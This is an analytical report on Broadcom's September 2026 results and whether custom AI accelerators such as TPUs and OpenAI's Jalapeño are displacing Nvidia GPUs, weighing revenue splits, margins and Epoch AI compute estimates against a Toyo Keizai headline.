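# Custom AI chips versus Nvidia GPUs: what Broadcom's September 2026 results show

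## What Broadcom reported and what Toyo Keizai concluded

Epoch AI, a research institute, defines AI accelerators as processors specialised for the huge amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which sells them to any buyer. GPUs descend from chips for drawing computer graphics. Several of the largest AI companies also have their own accelerators, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Broadcom, an American semiconductor and software company, helps some of these companies develop custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs.

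On 2 September 2026 Broadcom announced its results for the quarter that ended on 2 August. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that shipments of XPUs, its custom AI chips, had grown more than 3.5-fold in a year and that XPUs made up 73% of the company's AI revenue, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Eleven days later the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai drew a much broader conclusion from the same results in 東洋経済オンライン's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代 カスタムチップが性能でもGPUを凌駕* (2026), a headline that translates roughly as "Chip giant Broadcom's results show a change in the leading AI computing resource: custom chips surpass GPUs in performance too". Broadcom's results cover one supplier, and this report examines how far they and other evidence about chips, costs and orders support a conclusion about AI computing as a whole.

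### General-purpose and custom chips

Nvidia designs a GPU without knowing exactly what each customer will run on it. The same chip has to suit a laboratory training a new model and a bank running somebody else's, so it includes features that one or the other will hardly use. A company that commissions a custom chip can decide what its own workload needs and leave out much of the rest. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), customers can get higher performance from such chips in some uses. Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia* (2026) treats predictability as the deciding factor. Custom chips are worthwhile when a company knows which workloads it will run repeatedly, and Nvidia keeps its advantage where the work changes. Volume also matters, because developing a chip costs about the same whether the company needs ten thousand or a million of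 them.

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first accelerator, shows how the partners in an XPU divide the work. OpenAI designed the architecture, meaning the kinds of computing unit on the chip, the memory near them and the paths between them. When it unveiled the chip in June, OpenAI (2026) credited Broadcom with the silicon implementation and networking, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica with the boards and racks. Silicon implementation, or physical design, turns an architecture into an exact layout of transistors and wires that a factory can print. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) describes the same division, with OpenAI responsible for the core design, and lists lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia among the motives. The partners took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the factory.

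TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a commentary by a firm that reverse-engineers chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) found that TSMC also makes the custom chips of all five big cloud companies. ("ASIC", short for application-specific integrated circuit, is the general term for a chip with one purpose.) TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs too, so neither Broadcom nor Nvidia manufactures its own accelerators, and both need production capacity at the same factories.

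What Broadcom brings is mostly skill in moving data. On the September call Tan gave a list for Google's TPUs:

- SerDes, the circuits that send data off the chip at very high speed and receive them at the other end;
- links between one chip and the next;
- the integration of memory, both the small, fast kind on the chip itself (SRAM) and the tall stacks beside it (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM);
- advanced packaging, which mounts processors and memory stacks close together as one component.

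Tan called these strengths "very deep moats" against competitors. Google has nonetheless given work on the 8t, one of the two chips in its latest generation, to the Taiwanese designer MediaTek. Tan stressed to analysts that Broadcom's chip, the 8i, was shipping first, although the MediaTek project had begun earlier.

### Why a specialised chip can gain

Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the chips run huge amounts of text through a model, measure the error in its predictions and adjust billions of numerical weights to reduce it. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the chips run the finished model to answer requests. Jalapeño is for inference only. Tan said both Google chips that Broadcom shipped in the quarter were also optimised for inference.

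A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to every token (a word or a piece of one). During decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the weights again for each one. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes prefill as compute-intensive and decode as constrained more by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory.

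To illustrate the difference with round numbers, suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, and a chip reads 8 terabytes a second from memory and performs 5,000 trillion operations a second. Each token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of 200 billion operations. The chip takes 0.04 milliseconds to do this arithmetic and 12.5 milliseconds to read all the weights.

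The chip needs 12.5 milliseconds of reading and 400 milliseconds of arithmetic to process a 10,000-token prompt, so arithmetic limits its speed. It needs the same 12.5 milliseconds of reading but only 0.04 milliseconds of arithmetic to generate one token of the answer, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The reading time limits the chip to 80 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic units are.

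Operators partly reduce this problem by batching, which means serving many users in one pass so that reading the weights once yields a token for each user. In the example, reading and arithmetic would take equally long with a batch of about 310 users. But each user also has a KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the conversation's earlier tokens, which the chip has to read as well. Larger batches therefore raise a chip's total output but slow each user's answer. Much of inference chip design is an attempt to reduce that trade-off.

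A company that knows its own mix of long prompts and long answers can size the arithmetic units, memory and network to match. It can also shorten the distance data travels, which saves time and power. TechInsights, working from OpenAI's patents, places Jalapeño in the same broad family as Google's TPU. Both use a systolic array, a grid of multiplying units in which the weights stay in place while the input data moves through. Each Jalapeño core also has its own nearby slice of memory for weights and KV cache.

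There is good reason to think this advantage is real but limited. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use the same kind of stacked memory, so a custom chip has to win mainly by making better use of it. Nvidia also designs its GPUs for language models, which are now its customers' main business. Specialisation also creates software work. OpenAI acknowledges that each new family of models needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on a particular chip, and TechInsights considers the immaturity of that software a weak point of Jalapeño. One has to measure a given chip to know whether its advantage outweighs these limits.

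### The quarter to 2 August 2026

Broadcom (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $29.6 billion, up 86% from $16.0 billion a year earlier. AI revenue, which comes from XPUs and the networking chips that connect accelerators, was $16.7 billion, up 221% from a year earlier and 54% from the previous quarter. AI revenue was therefore about $5.2 billion a year earlier, and its increase accounts for roughly five-sixths of the company's growth. Other semiconductors brought in $4.2 billion, and infrastructure software, chiefly the VMware business that Broadcom bought in 2023, brought in $8.8 billion.

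The two XPU figures come from Tan's remarks on the call, not from the press release. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes those remarks at length, and its wording matches the transcript. Tan also said that AI networking revenue had grown more than 2.5-fold. The 73% is a share of Broadcom's own AI revenue and does not measure other companies' sales.

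Tan named three chips among the quarter's shipments. Broadcom shipped Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU, in high volume to Google and to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Google designed Ironwood, so the chip is not strictly custom for Anthropic. Broadcom also began production shipments to Google of the TPU 8i, which has more memory and bandwidth than Ironwood. The third chip, Jalapeño, went to OpenAI, which on 25 August was still qualifying it for production and planned to start deploying it by the end of the year. Tan expected production shipments of a fourth chip, Meta's MTIA, in the following quarter. Broadcom now counts six XPU customers, up from the three it had in September 2025 according to SiliconANGLE's account of its earlier results.

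On the call, Tan also rated the TPU 8i as comparable to, and possibly better than, Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation that began shipping in 2026. Tan said Jalapeño outperforms the preceding Nvidia generation, Grace Blackwell, at inference. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Tan then called Jalapeño comparable to Vera Rubin on OpenAI's workloads and said, more generally, that a company that co-develops a chip for its own workloads "will outperform any GPU".

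The general lesson goes further than the comparisons support. Tan says only that the chips are "comparable" to Nvidia's newest product, and the one clear advantage he claims is over the previous generation. His company also sells the chips. But the lesson applies only to the customer's own workloads, which makes it more plausible than it first sounds.

### The article and its two claims

The editorial team of Strainer, a Japanese publisher of company-earnings analysis, wrote the article for a regular Toyo Keizai series on foreign companies. The opening is free, and the remaining 4,282 characters are for subscribers. The opening describes Broadcom as having narrowed its AI business to six developers of frontier models, the most capable models of the day. It then gives the results, the chips and their buyers much as above. It includes an operating profit of $20.1 billion, which is Broadcom's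 adjusted figure and excludes about $2.0 billion of share-based pay and a similar amount of write-downs on past acquisitions. Under standard American accounting rules, the operating profit was $16.0 billion.

Four section headings, also free to read, outline the argument:

- Anthropic overtakes Google as the largest customer
- Custom chips outperformed GPUs as well
- A chipmaker became a provider of finance
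- The bottleneck moved to land, power and buildings, and to components

All four headings match what Broadcom's executives told analysts on 2 September. Tan expects Anthropic to become the largest XPU customer in 2027, so the heading is a forecast on that point. The heading on finance fits Broadcom's scheme with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to fund computing for Anthropic and OpenAI. The heading on bottlenecks fits Tan's worry that customers' data centres may not be ready when the chips are. The heading on performance probably rests on Tan's comparisons with Nvidia or on the tests that OpenAI published a week earlier, though the free part of the article cites no test.

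Toyo Keizai's headline claims both that custom chips are replacing GPUs as the main source of AI compute and that they outperform GPUs. These claims are better considered separately, because either could be true without the other. A slower chip can take over a market if it is cheap enough or if the faster one is sold out. A custom chip that is excellent at its owner's work may also remain a small part of the market because everyone else keeps buying from Nvidia.

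The best argument for the claim about compute came from Tan on the call. He believes that the vast majority of today's demand for AI computing comes from a handful of companies that develop frontier models, and that all of them are Broadcom XPU customers and are expanding with XPUs. If that is right, custom chips could become the main source of compute even if none were sold to the thousands of smaller buyers who use GPUs. The argument is weak because a company can expand its use of XPUs while buying still more GPUs. On the day of the results, Wheatley (2026) wrote in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* that Nvidia's GPUs still power the majority of AI workloads. Settling the question requires figures for the whole market, which one supplier's accounts don't include.

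The claim about performance is less clear, because "performance" might mean speed for one user, total output, or output per watt, and "GPU" might mean this year's or last year's. It also matters whether the work is training or inference. TechInsights does not treat Jalapeño as a direct competitor to Nvidia, because it does only inference and OpenAI keeps it for its own use. In the same post that announced Jalapeño's lead over Nvidia's chips, OpenAI wrote that it would keep deploying Nvidia's accelerators widely, for both inference and training.

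## What the 3.5-fold growth and the 73% share measure

Tan's 73% is the share of Broadcom's AI revenue that came from XPUs. The rest came from networking, which covers the switches, routers, lasers and signal processors that carry data between accelerators. Broadcom sells no GPUs, so the XPU share could still have been 73% if Nvidia had sold twice or half as many chips in the quarter.

GPU sales indirectly affect the XPU share because GPU data centres also need switches, and some use Broadcom's. Charlie Kawwas, who heads Broadcom's chip business, told analysts in September that big AI companies use its Tomahawk 6 switch even when they don't use its XPUs, according to Statementdog's transcript. A boom in GPU data centres can therefore lower the XPU share by raising Broadcom's networking sales, and the share can rise during a lull even if Broadcom sells no more XPUs.

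Toyo Keizai's argument depends on a different number, the share of their computing that Broadcom's customers do on XPUs rather than GPUs. On the September 2025 earnings call, Harsh Kumar, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Sandler, asked whether XPUs would eventually have a bigger share than GPUs at the existing customers. In Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Tan agrees that this is "a logical conclusion" and describes a process of several years in which customers rely more on XPUs with each generation as their software matures. He gives no figure for how far along they are.

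### The split in dollars

Broadcom reports revenue for only two segments, semiconductors and software, so the split of AI revenue between XPUs and networking has to be calculated from the percentages that Tan gives on calls. In the quarter to 2 August 2026, XPUs made up 73% of the $16.7 billion in AI revenue, or about $12.2 billion, and networking made up the other $4.5 billion. A year earlier, according to Alpha Spread, Tan put XPUs at 65% of $5.2 billion, or about $3.4 billion, which leaves $1.8 billion for networking.

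XPU revenue therefore grew about 3.6-fold over the year and networking revenue about 2.5-fold. These figures agree with the growth rates Tan reported on the call, allowing for his rounding.

The match suggests that Tan used "shipments" to mean the dollar value of XPUs, not the number of chips. Broadcom publishes no chip count, so this is an inference, but his wording supports it. He described the same shipments as 73% of AI revenue, which makes sense only for an amount of money. In June he also compared new orders with "the $10.8 billion we shipped", according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

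If that reading is right, the 3.5-fold figure does not measure growth in the number of chips Broadcom delivered. Chip deliveries probably grew less than revenue, because each new generation of XPU sells for more than the last, according to Tan. But newer chips also do more work, so the computing capacity customers received may have grown faster than the number of chips.

### Quarter by quarter

Comparing two August quarters could mislead if either was unusual, so the table adds the quarters around them. XPU and networking revenue are calculated from the shares that Tan gave. He put networking at 40% of AI revenue in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* and at almost 40% a year later. AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records no revenue split from him on the December 2025 call, where he said only that the custom accelerator business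 had more than doubled in a year. The total for February 2026 is Tan's rough half-year figure of $19 billion minus the May quarter. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Quarter ending | AI revenue | XPU share | XPUs | Networking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $4.4bn | 60% | $2.6bn | $1.8bn |
| August 2025 | $5.2bn | 65% | $3.4bn | $1.8bn |
| November 2025 | $6.5bn | – | – | – |
| February 2026 | about $8bn | – | – | – |
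| May 2026 | $10.8bn | just over 60% | $6.5bn | $4.3bn |
| August 2026 | $16.7bn | 73% | $12.2bn | $4.5bn |

The XPU share was about the same in May 2026 as in May 2025, because XPU and networking revenue had both grown roughly 2.5-fold. It rose in the next quarter, when XPU revenue almost doubled and networking revenue hardly changed. That quarter also accounts for much of the 3.5-fold growth in XPU revenue. Measured from May to May, XPU revenue grew about 2.5-fold, which is still very fast.

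Timing explains some of the swing. In December Tan said customers were building out their data centres before installing accelerators, according to AlphaStreet, so some bought switches first and XPUs later. In June he called networking's 40% share a case where the "stars align", with heavy sales to data centres that don't use XPUs on top of sales to those that do. He thought about 30% was more normal, which would make May the unusual quarter and August's 27% close to normal.

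Tan hasn't reliably predicted this mix. Early in 2025 he expected networking's share to fall from 40%, but a quarter later it had not. In September 2025 he expected the share to decline in fiscal 2026, but by May 2026 it was back near its peak.

Broadcom's order book is better evidence of its normal mix than one quarter's revenue, because orders spread over 18 months depend much less on the timing of particular deliveries. In December 2025 the company had $73 billion of AI orders to deliver over the next 18 months, and Tan estimated that perhaps $20 billion of them were for products other than XPUs. XPUs were therefore about 73% of the orders, the same share as in the August quarter's revenue, so it seems likely that 73% is close to the normal mix at present. Tan said in September that he expects networking revenue to grow as fast as XPU revenue over the next few years, which would leave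 the share roughly where it is.

### Memory, prices and racks

Part of what Broadcom charges for an XPU covers components it buys from other companies. The component its executives mention most often is high-bandwidth memory. Kirsten Spears, then the chief financial officer, said on the December call that Broadcom passes this memory's cost on to the customer. Revenue therefore rises when an XPU contains more memory, or more expensive memory, even if Broadcom's own contribution stays the same.

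Suppose, using invented numbers, that an XPU sells for $10,000 and costs Broadcom $5,000, including $3,000 for memory. Its gross margin, the share of the price left after these direct costs, is 50%. If the next version needs $6,000 of memory and Broadcom raises the price by exactly the extra $3,000, revenue per chip rises by 30% but profit stays at $5,000, so the gross margin falls to 38%. Growth from reselling memory at cost should therefore lower the gross margin.

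Amie Thuener, who succeeded Spears in June, expects Broadcom's company-wide gross margin to be about 73% in the quarter to 1 November, down from 78% a year earlier. She attributed the decline to "the increasing mix of XPUs with their increasing memory content", according to Statementdog's transcript. Spears said in June that custom chips have lower margins than much of the chip business and that AI networking has "very rich" margins.

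Thuener put the chip segment's margin at about 76% in the prepared remarks, then corrected it to 67% in a later answer on the same call. Broadcom's accounts support the correction. Software, with a margin of 94%, contributed about $8.2 billion of the company's $22.2 billion in adjusted gross profit, and the remaining $14.0 billion is 67% of the chip segment's $20.8 billion in revenue. The segment's margin had therefore dropped by three points from about 70% in the May quarter, whereas the uncorrected figure would suggest that the XPU boom had made Broadcom's chips more profitable.

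Over the full year, though, the margin gives much less support than it does in the latest quarter to the idea that resold memory is inflating XPU revenue. The chip segment's margin was about 67% in both August 2025 and August 2026, even though XPUs grew from 37% of its revenue to nearly 60%. Either XPUs became more profitable or something else in the segment offset their effect on the margin. The company-wide margin fell from 78% to 75% over the same year, mainly because software, which has by far the highest margin, shrank from 43% of revenue to 30%.

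Broadcom's accounts also allow a rough upper limit on the effect of memory. Its adjusted cost of revenue, which covers the direct cost of everything it sells, rose by $3.9 billion over the year, from $3.5 billion to $7.4 billion, while XPU revenue rose by $8.8 billion. If the whole increase in costs were memory for XPUs, XPU revenue would still have grown about 2.4-fold without it. This assumption must overstate the increase in memory costs, because Broadcom also pays for making many more processors and switches. Unless costs in the rest of the business fell sharply, resold components cannot account for most of the growth.

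The effect of prices is harder to separate out. Tan said in June that the price of an XPU would go up "very dramatically" as designs add on-chip memory, general-purpose processor cores, several pieces of silicon in one package and more high-bandwidth memory. Higher prices can increase XPUs' share of AI revenue as well as the growth rate. If XPUs were 60% of AI revenue and their price doubled, while the number sold and networking revenue stayed the same, their share would rise to 75%. Nothing suggests that prices doubled between May and August, but XPUs' share of revenue can rise without an increase in the number of chips per switch.

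It is also unclear whether XPU revenue includes complete racks, the cabinets that hold accelerators with their power supplies, cooling and cabling. In September 2025 Tan announced that a new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of AI racks, and in December he identified the customer as Anthropic. He called the order "a system sale" for which Broadcom would take full responsibility, and Spears warned that racks would lower the gross margin because they would contain more parts from other suppliers. By June the plan seemed to have changed. When an analyst asked about racks and chips, Tan answered "No rack. It's all chips", according to MarketBeat. But in September 2026 he told analysts that customers ask for computing capacity as chips or, in some cases, as racks. Any racks Broadcom delivered in the August quarter fall under the same limit as memory, since buying their parts would have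 added to its costs.

### A handful of buyers

The growth is real despite these complications. XPU revenue rose from about a fifth of Broadcom's total revenue in August 2025 to about two-fifths a year later. The chip segment's operating margin, which accounts for research and overheads, also rose, from 57% to 61%, because revenue grew 127% while operating expenses grew only 22%. But XPU revenue was only $3.4 billion in the earlier quarter, so a few large deliveries were enough to multiply it.

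Anthropic's first order may have been one of them. According to Alpha Spread, Tan said in September 2025 that Broadcom would finish delivering it in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on 2 August. Broadcom doesn't publish XPU revenue by customer, so we can't tell how much of the $12.2 billion came from Anthropic, but an order of more than $10 billion is very large relative to that total. Even with no change in anyone's plans, the XPU share would have been 67% instead of 73% if customers had taken $3 billion of XPUs a few weeks later.

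Some evidence suggests that the growth is broader than this. When an analyst asked in December whether one customer was driving the next quarter's growth, Tan described it as "a real mixed bag" of existing customers and existing XPUs. In the August quarter, though, the only chip he described as shipping in high volume was Ironwood, which went to Google and Anthropic. Production shipments of the TPU 8i had only just begun, and Tan gave no volume for the Jalapeño chips Broadcom shipped to OpenAI. According to MarketBeat, Broadcom did not expect to start shipping to its two unnamed customers until late 2026. Broadcom may also have sold older designs to other customers, but most of the jump since May probably came from a single Google design with two buyers.

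## Broadcom's sales beside Nvidia's and the rest of the market

Nvidia is the natural company to compare with Broadcom, because it sells far more accelerators than anyone else. Its fiscal quarters also end about a week before Broadcom's, so their results cover almost the same months.

### Revenue in matching quarters

Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion in revenue for the quarter to 26 July 2026 from its data-centre business, which sells AI accelerators and related equipment. That was 5.3 times Broadcom's AI revenue of $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August.

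In the following quarter, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about five times Broadcom's forecast AI revenue. That revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or 93% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion. In September, Broadcom forecast AI revenue of $21.7 billion for the quarter to 1 November. If Broadcom beat that forecast by 7%, as Nvidia did with its own revenue forecast for the quarter, the ratio would still be 4.6 to one.

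| Quarters ending | Nvidia, data centre | Broadcom, AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2025 | $41.0bn | $5.2bn | 7.9 |
| October and November 2025 | $51.2bn | $6.5bn | 7.9 |
| July and August 2026 | $89.0bn | $16.7bn | 5.3 |
| October and November 2026 | $107.6bn | $21.7bn (forecast) | 5.0 |

Nvidia's figures for 2025 follow from the growth rates in its 2026 releases.

Broadcom is growing faster than Nvidia. Its AI revenue rose 221% in the year to August, against 117% for Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and its share of the two companies' combined sales went from 11% to 16%. But Nvidia added $48 billion to its quarterly sales over that year while Broadcom added $11.5 billion, so the gap in dollars widened. If both companies kept growing at the annual rates in the latest pair of quarters, 236% and 110%, Broadcom would catch up in just under three and a half years. By then each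 would be selling more than $1.3 trillion of hardware a quarter, so this is not a realistic forecast. Both rates will have to fall, and whether Broadcom catches up depends on whether its rate stays well above Nvidia's as they do.

The recent gain also looks smaller over a longer period. The Next Platform's *Broadcom May Become The Biggest Counterbalance To Nvidia* puts Broadcom's AI revenue at $1.9 billion in fiscal 2022 and $3.8 billion in fiscal 2023. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its nearest fiscal years was $15.0 billion and $47.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's lead grew from about eight to one to about twelve to one in the rush for GPUs after ChatGPT's release, then fell back to eight to one by mid-2025. (Nvidia's fiscal years end about three months later than Broadcom's, so the annual ratios slightly exaggerate its lead.) Part of Broadcom's gain therefore only restored its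 2022 position relative to Nvidia, and most of its advance beyond that has come since late 2025.

Sales also don't show what buyers would have chosen if every chip had been available. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the next fiscal year, but shortages would hold growth to about 70%. When GPUs are in short supply, a rising XPU share may partly reflect which companies secured factory capacity and memory.

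### What the dollars include

Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes networking equipment, general-purpose processors and some complete servers as well as GPUs. Broadcom's AI revenue also includes networking, so it makes sense to exclude networking from both totals. Epoch AI found that compute products made up 80–85% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in recent years. If that share held in the July quarter, they brought in $71–76 billion, about six times Broadcom's $12.2 billion from XPUs. Excluding networking slightly widens Nvidia's lead because networking is a smaller share of its sales than of Broadcom's.

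Not all of this compute revenue comes from GPUs. Nvidia's Grace processors, which work alongside its GPUs, brought in more than $5 billion over the 12 months to July, according to Kress. Epoch AI estimates that cloud services and software make up only a few per cent of compute revenue. Together, these are too small to explain much of Nvidia's six-to-one lead.

The difference in chip prices matters much more. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for an Ironwood TPU, with a plausible range of $9,800 to $14,700, and that Nvidia's revenue per GPU is $38,000 to $49,000 in GB300 systems, which use the later version of Blackwell. Manufacturing costs are much closer. Epoch AI estimates them at $4,600 to $5,500 for an Ironwood and $5,700 to $7,300 for a B200, the GPU in the earlier Blackwell systems.

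Much of the price difference is therefore profit. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, while Epoch AI thinks Broadcom's margin on TPUs is about 60% and possibly as low as 50%. At margins of 75% and 60%, a chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $20,000 from Nvidia and $12,500 from Broadcom. The extra $7,500 adds to Nvidia's revenue but not to the buyer's computing capacity, so comparing sales in dollars understates how much computing Broadcom's customers receive.

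### Estimates of computing capacity

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database is meant to correct for this by converting each chip into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second on 8-bit numbers by the H100's peak. An Ironwood can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million Ironwoods count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

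Working out how many chips each company sold is harder, since most don't publish the number. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with reported compute revenue, divides it among the chip models using executives' comments on the mix, and then divides by estimated prices. For Google, it starts with Broadcom's AI revenue, subtracts revenue from networking and other customers' XPUs, and divides by a price built up from the costs of silicon, memory and packaging plus Broadcom's margin.

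Voronoi's *Ranked* gives figures in this unit for the fourth quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents sold | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Nvidia sold three times as much computing capacity as Google, but its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was nearly eight times Broadcom's AI revenue. The months don't match exactly, and Broadcom had other XPU customers, but the gap between the two ratios is large enough to show that revenue is a poor guide to computing capacity. Toyo Keizai's claim is much stronger when judged by capacity than by revenue. Still, Google's and Amazon's custom chips together made up only 26.5% of the capacity sold, against 70.6% for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs.

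Errors in Epoch AI's estimates probably don't hide a lead for custom chips. Most of its figures have a 90% interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. If Nvidia's true figure were 1.5 times lower and Google's and Amazon's were both 1.5 times higher, Nvidia would still have sold about 2.0 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.8 million for Google and Amazon together. Errors that large, all favoring custom chips, are unlikely, especially since Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures.

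Epoch AI's record shows that the other figures can be well off. In January 2026 it published an estimate of 2.5 million for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and a month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales was closer, with an estimate of 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025 compared with Nvidia's count of 3 million. The TPU figures depend heavily on price. Another research firm estimated the price of an Ironwood at $8,000 instead of $12,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue.

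These numbers predate most of the XPU boom. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the chips were also more powerful. This estimate is consistent with the 88% rise in Broadcom's XPU revenue between its May and August quarters. But it doesn't independently confirm that rise if it was based on Broadcom's revenue, as Epoch AI's earlier estimates were.

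Over the same period, Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew from $51.2 billion in the October 2025 quarter to $89.0 billion in the July 2026 quarter. As a rough estimate, if its computing capacity grew by the same proportion, it rose from 2.96 million to about 5.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's capacity would then be 2.6 times the TPU figure, modestly down from three times. If a dollar bought more Nvidia compute in 2026 than in 2025, the ratio fell less, or perhaps not at all.

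You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* supports the more cautious reading. It estimates that the capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. TPU capacity also roughly doubled in the three quarters after the end of 2025, so TPUs may have done little more than keep up with the market. Broadcom's 3.5-fold growth makes it sound as if the company is taking over the market partly because the whole market is growing so quickly.

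Peak operations are an imperfect measure of useful work, especially in inference, where memory bandwidth often limits a chip. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined chip sales with an index of inference performance. It found that capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks, had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents evidently miss much of what newer hardware can do. Accounting for this could favour either custom chips built for inference or Nvidia's latest systems, but the total doesn't show which.

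The growth of inference is nevertheless one of the better reasons to expect custom chips to gain. In August 2026, analysts at the research firm Bernstein predicted that custom chips would take a larger share of the accelerator market as the industry's emphasis moved from training to inference, according to Sina's *机构：定制AI芯片或将占据更多AI加速器市场份额* (2026). The article's figure for the whole market in 2027, $50 billion, must be a mistake, since Nvidia's data-centre business alone sold more than that in a single quarter. The argument about inference doesn't depend on that figure, but it is a prediction about sales that haven't happened yet.

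### Custom chips made without Broadcom

Broadcom's accounts don't cover all the custom chips relevant to Toyo Keizai's claim. The largest group they omit is probably Amazon's Trainium line, which Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs with the outside firms Marvell and Alchip. Amazon mostly uses the chips itself or rents them out through its cloud, so it reports no chip sales comparable with Nvidia's.

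Amazon's Trainium is an extreme example of how spending on chips can be a misleading measure of the computing power they provide. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. At that price, Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would have cost about $5.6 billion. Epoch counts 1.5 of them as one H100, which makes them equivalent to about 930,000 H100s. Even at $20,000 each, which is below most estimates of their price, that many H100s would have cost nearly $19 billion, more than three times as much.

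Epoch AI had too little evidence to count Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. Morgan Stanley forecast early on that TSMC would make about 180,000 of them that year. Epoch AI's TPU model also starts from Broadcom's revenue, so it would miss any TPU 8t chips that Google obtains through MediaTek. Epoch AI leaves out Microsoft's Maia chips and Meta's custom chips, saying that both companies produce far fewer than Google and Amazon.

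All these gaps make the custom share look too small, but GPUs from Nvidia and AMD led custom chips from Google and Amazon by about 2 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. To close that lead, the missing chips would have needed twice the capacity of all the TPUs Google received that quarter. The gaps matter more for 2026, as production of Trainium3 and the 8t grows.

The categories are also becoming less distinct. Google began selling TPU systems for use in customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, although the investor Tunguz notes that Google expects most of the revenue in 2027. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in late October OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them. Now that several competing companies can buy or rent TPUs, they are custom chips only in the sense that Google designed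 them for its own needs first.

Nvidia has also started to sell a specialised chip. Its Groq 3 LPX is a rack of accelerators designed for fast inference, and Kress told analysts in August that volume shipments would begin later that quarter. Nvidia will count LPX revenue in its data-centre total even though the chip isn't a GPU. If specialised chips take over inference, some of the sales may still go to Nvidia.

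### Installed compute and individual companies

New sales indicate where the market is heading, but the claim that custom chips are the main source of compute is about the chips companies are running. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents of chips by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation, assuming a chip takes a quarter to go from sale to use.

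Google's TPUs accounted for about 4 million of the 20 million and Amazon's Trainium2 chips for nearly 1 million, so custom chips made up about a quarter of the installed total. Their share of new sales in the last quarter of 2025 was almost the same, at 26.5%. A chip type's share of the installed total rises only if its share of new sales is higher, and both numbers are too uncertain for such a small difference to show that custom chips were gaining share.

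This could change quickly because the market is growing fast. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of all the capacity ever sold is less than a year old. If custom chips went from a quarter of new sales to half and stayed there, they would make up about 40% of all capacity sold after one year (half of the new 60% plus a quarter of the old 40%). They could displace the GPUs already in data centres in less than a decade, but they would first need a much larger share of new sales than they had in late 2025.

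Custom chips already lead at Google. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, and TPUs made up around four-fifths of that capacity. The change that Toyo Keizai describes had already happened at Google before the results that prompted the article.

Anthropic may be in a similar position, but the evidence is weaker. It uses both TPUs and Trainium, and Epoch AI guesses that it uses 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips, which would be 560,000 to 840,000 H100-equivalents. Ownership data can't settle the question, because Epoch AI counts TPUs as Google's and Trainium chips as Amazon's even when Anthropic rents them.

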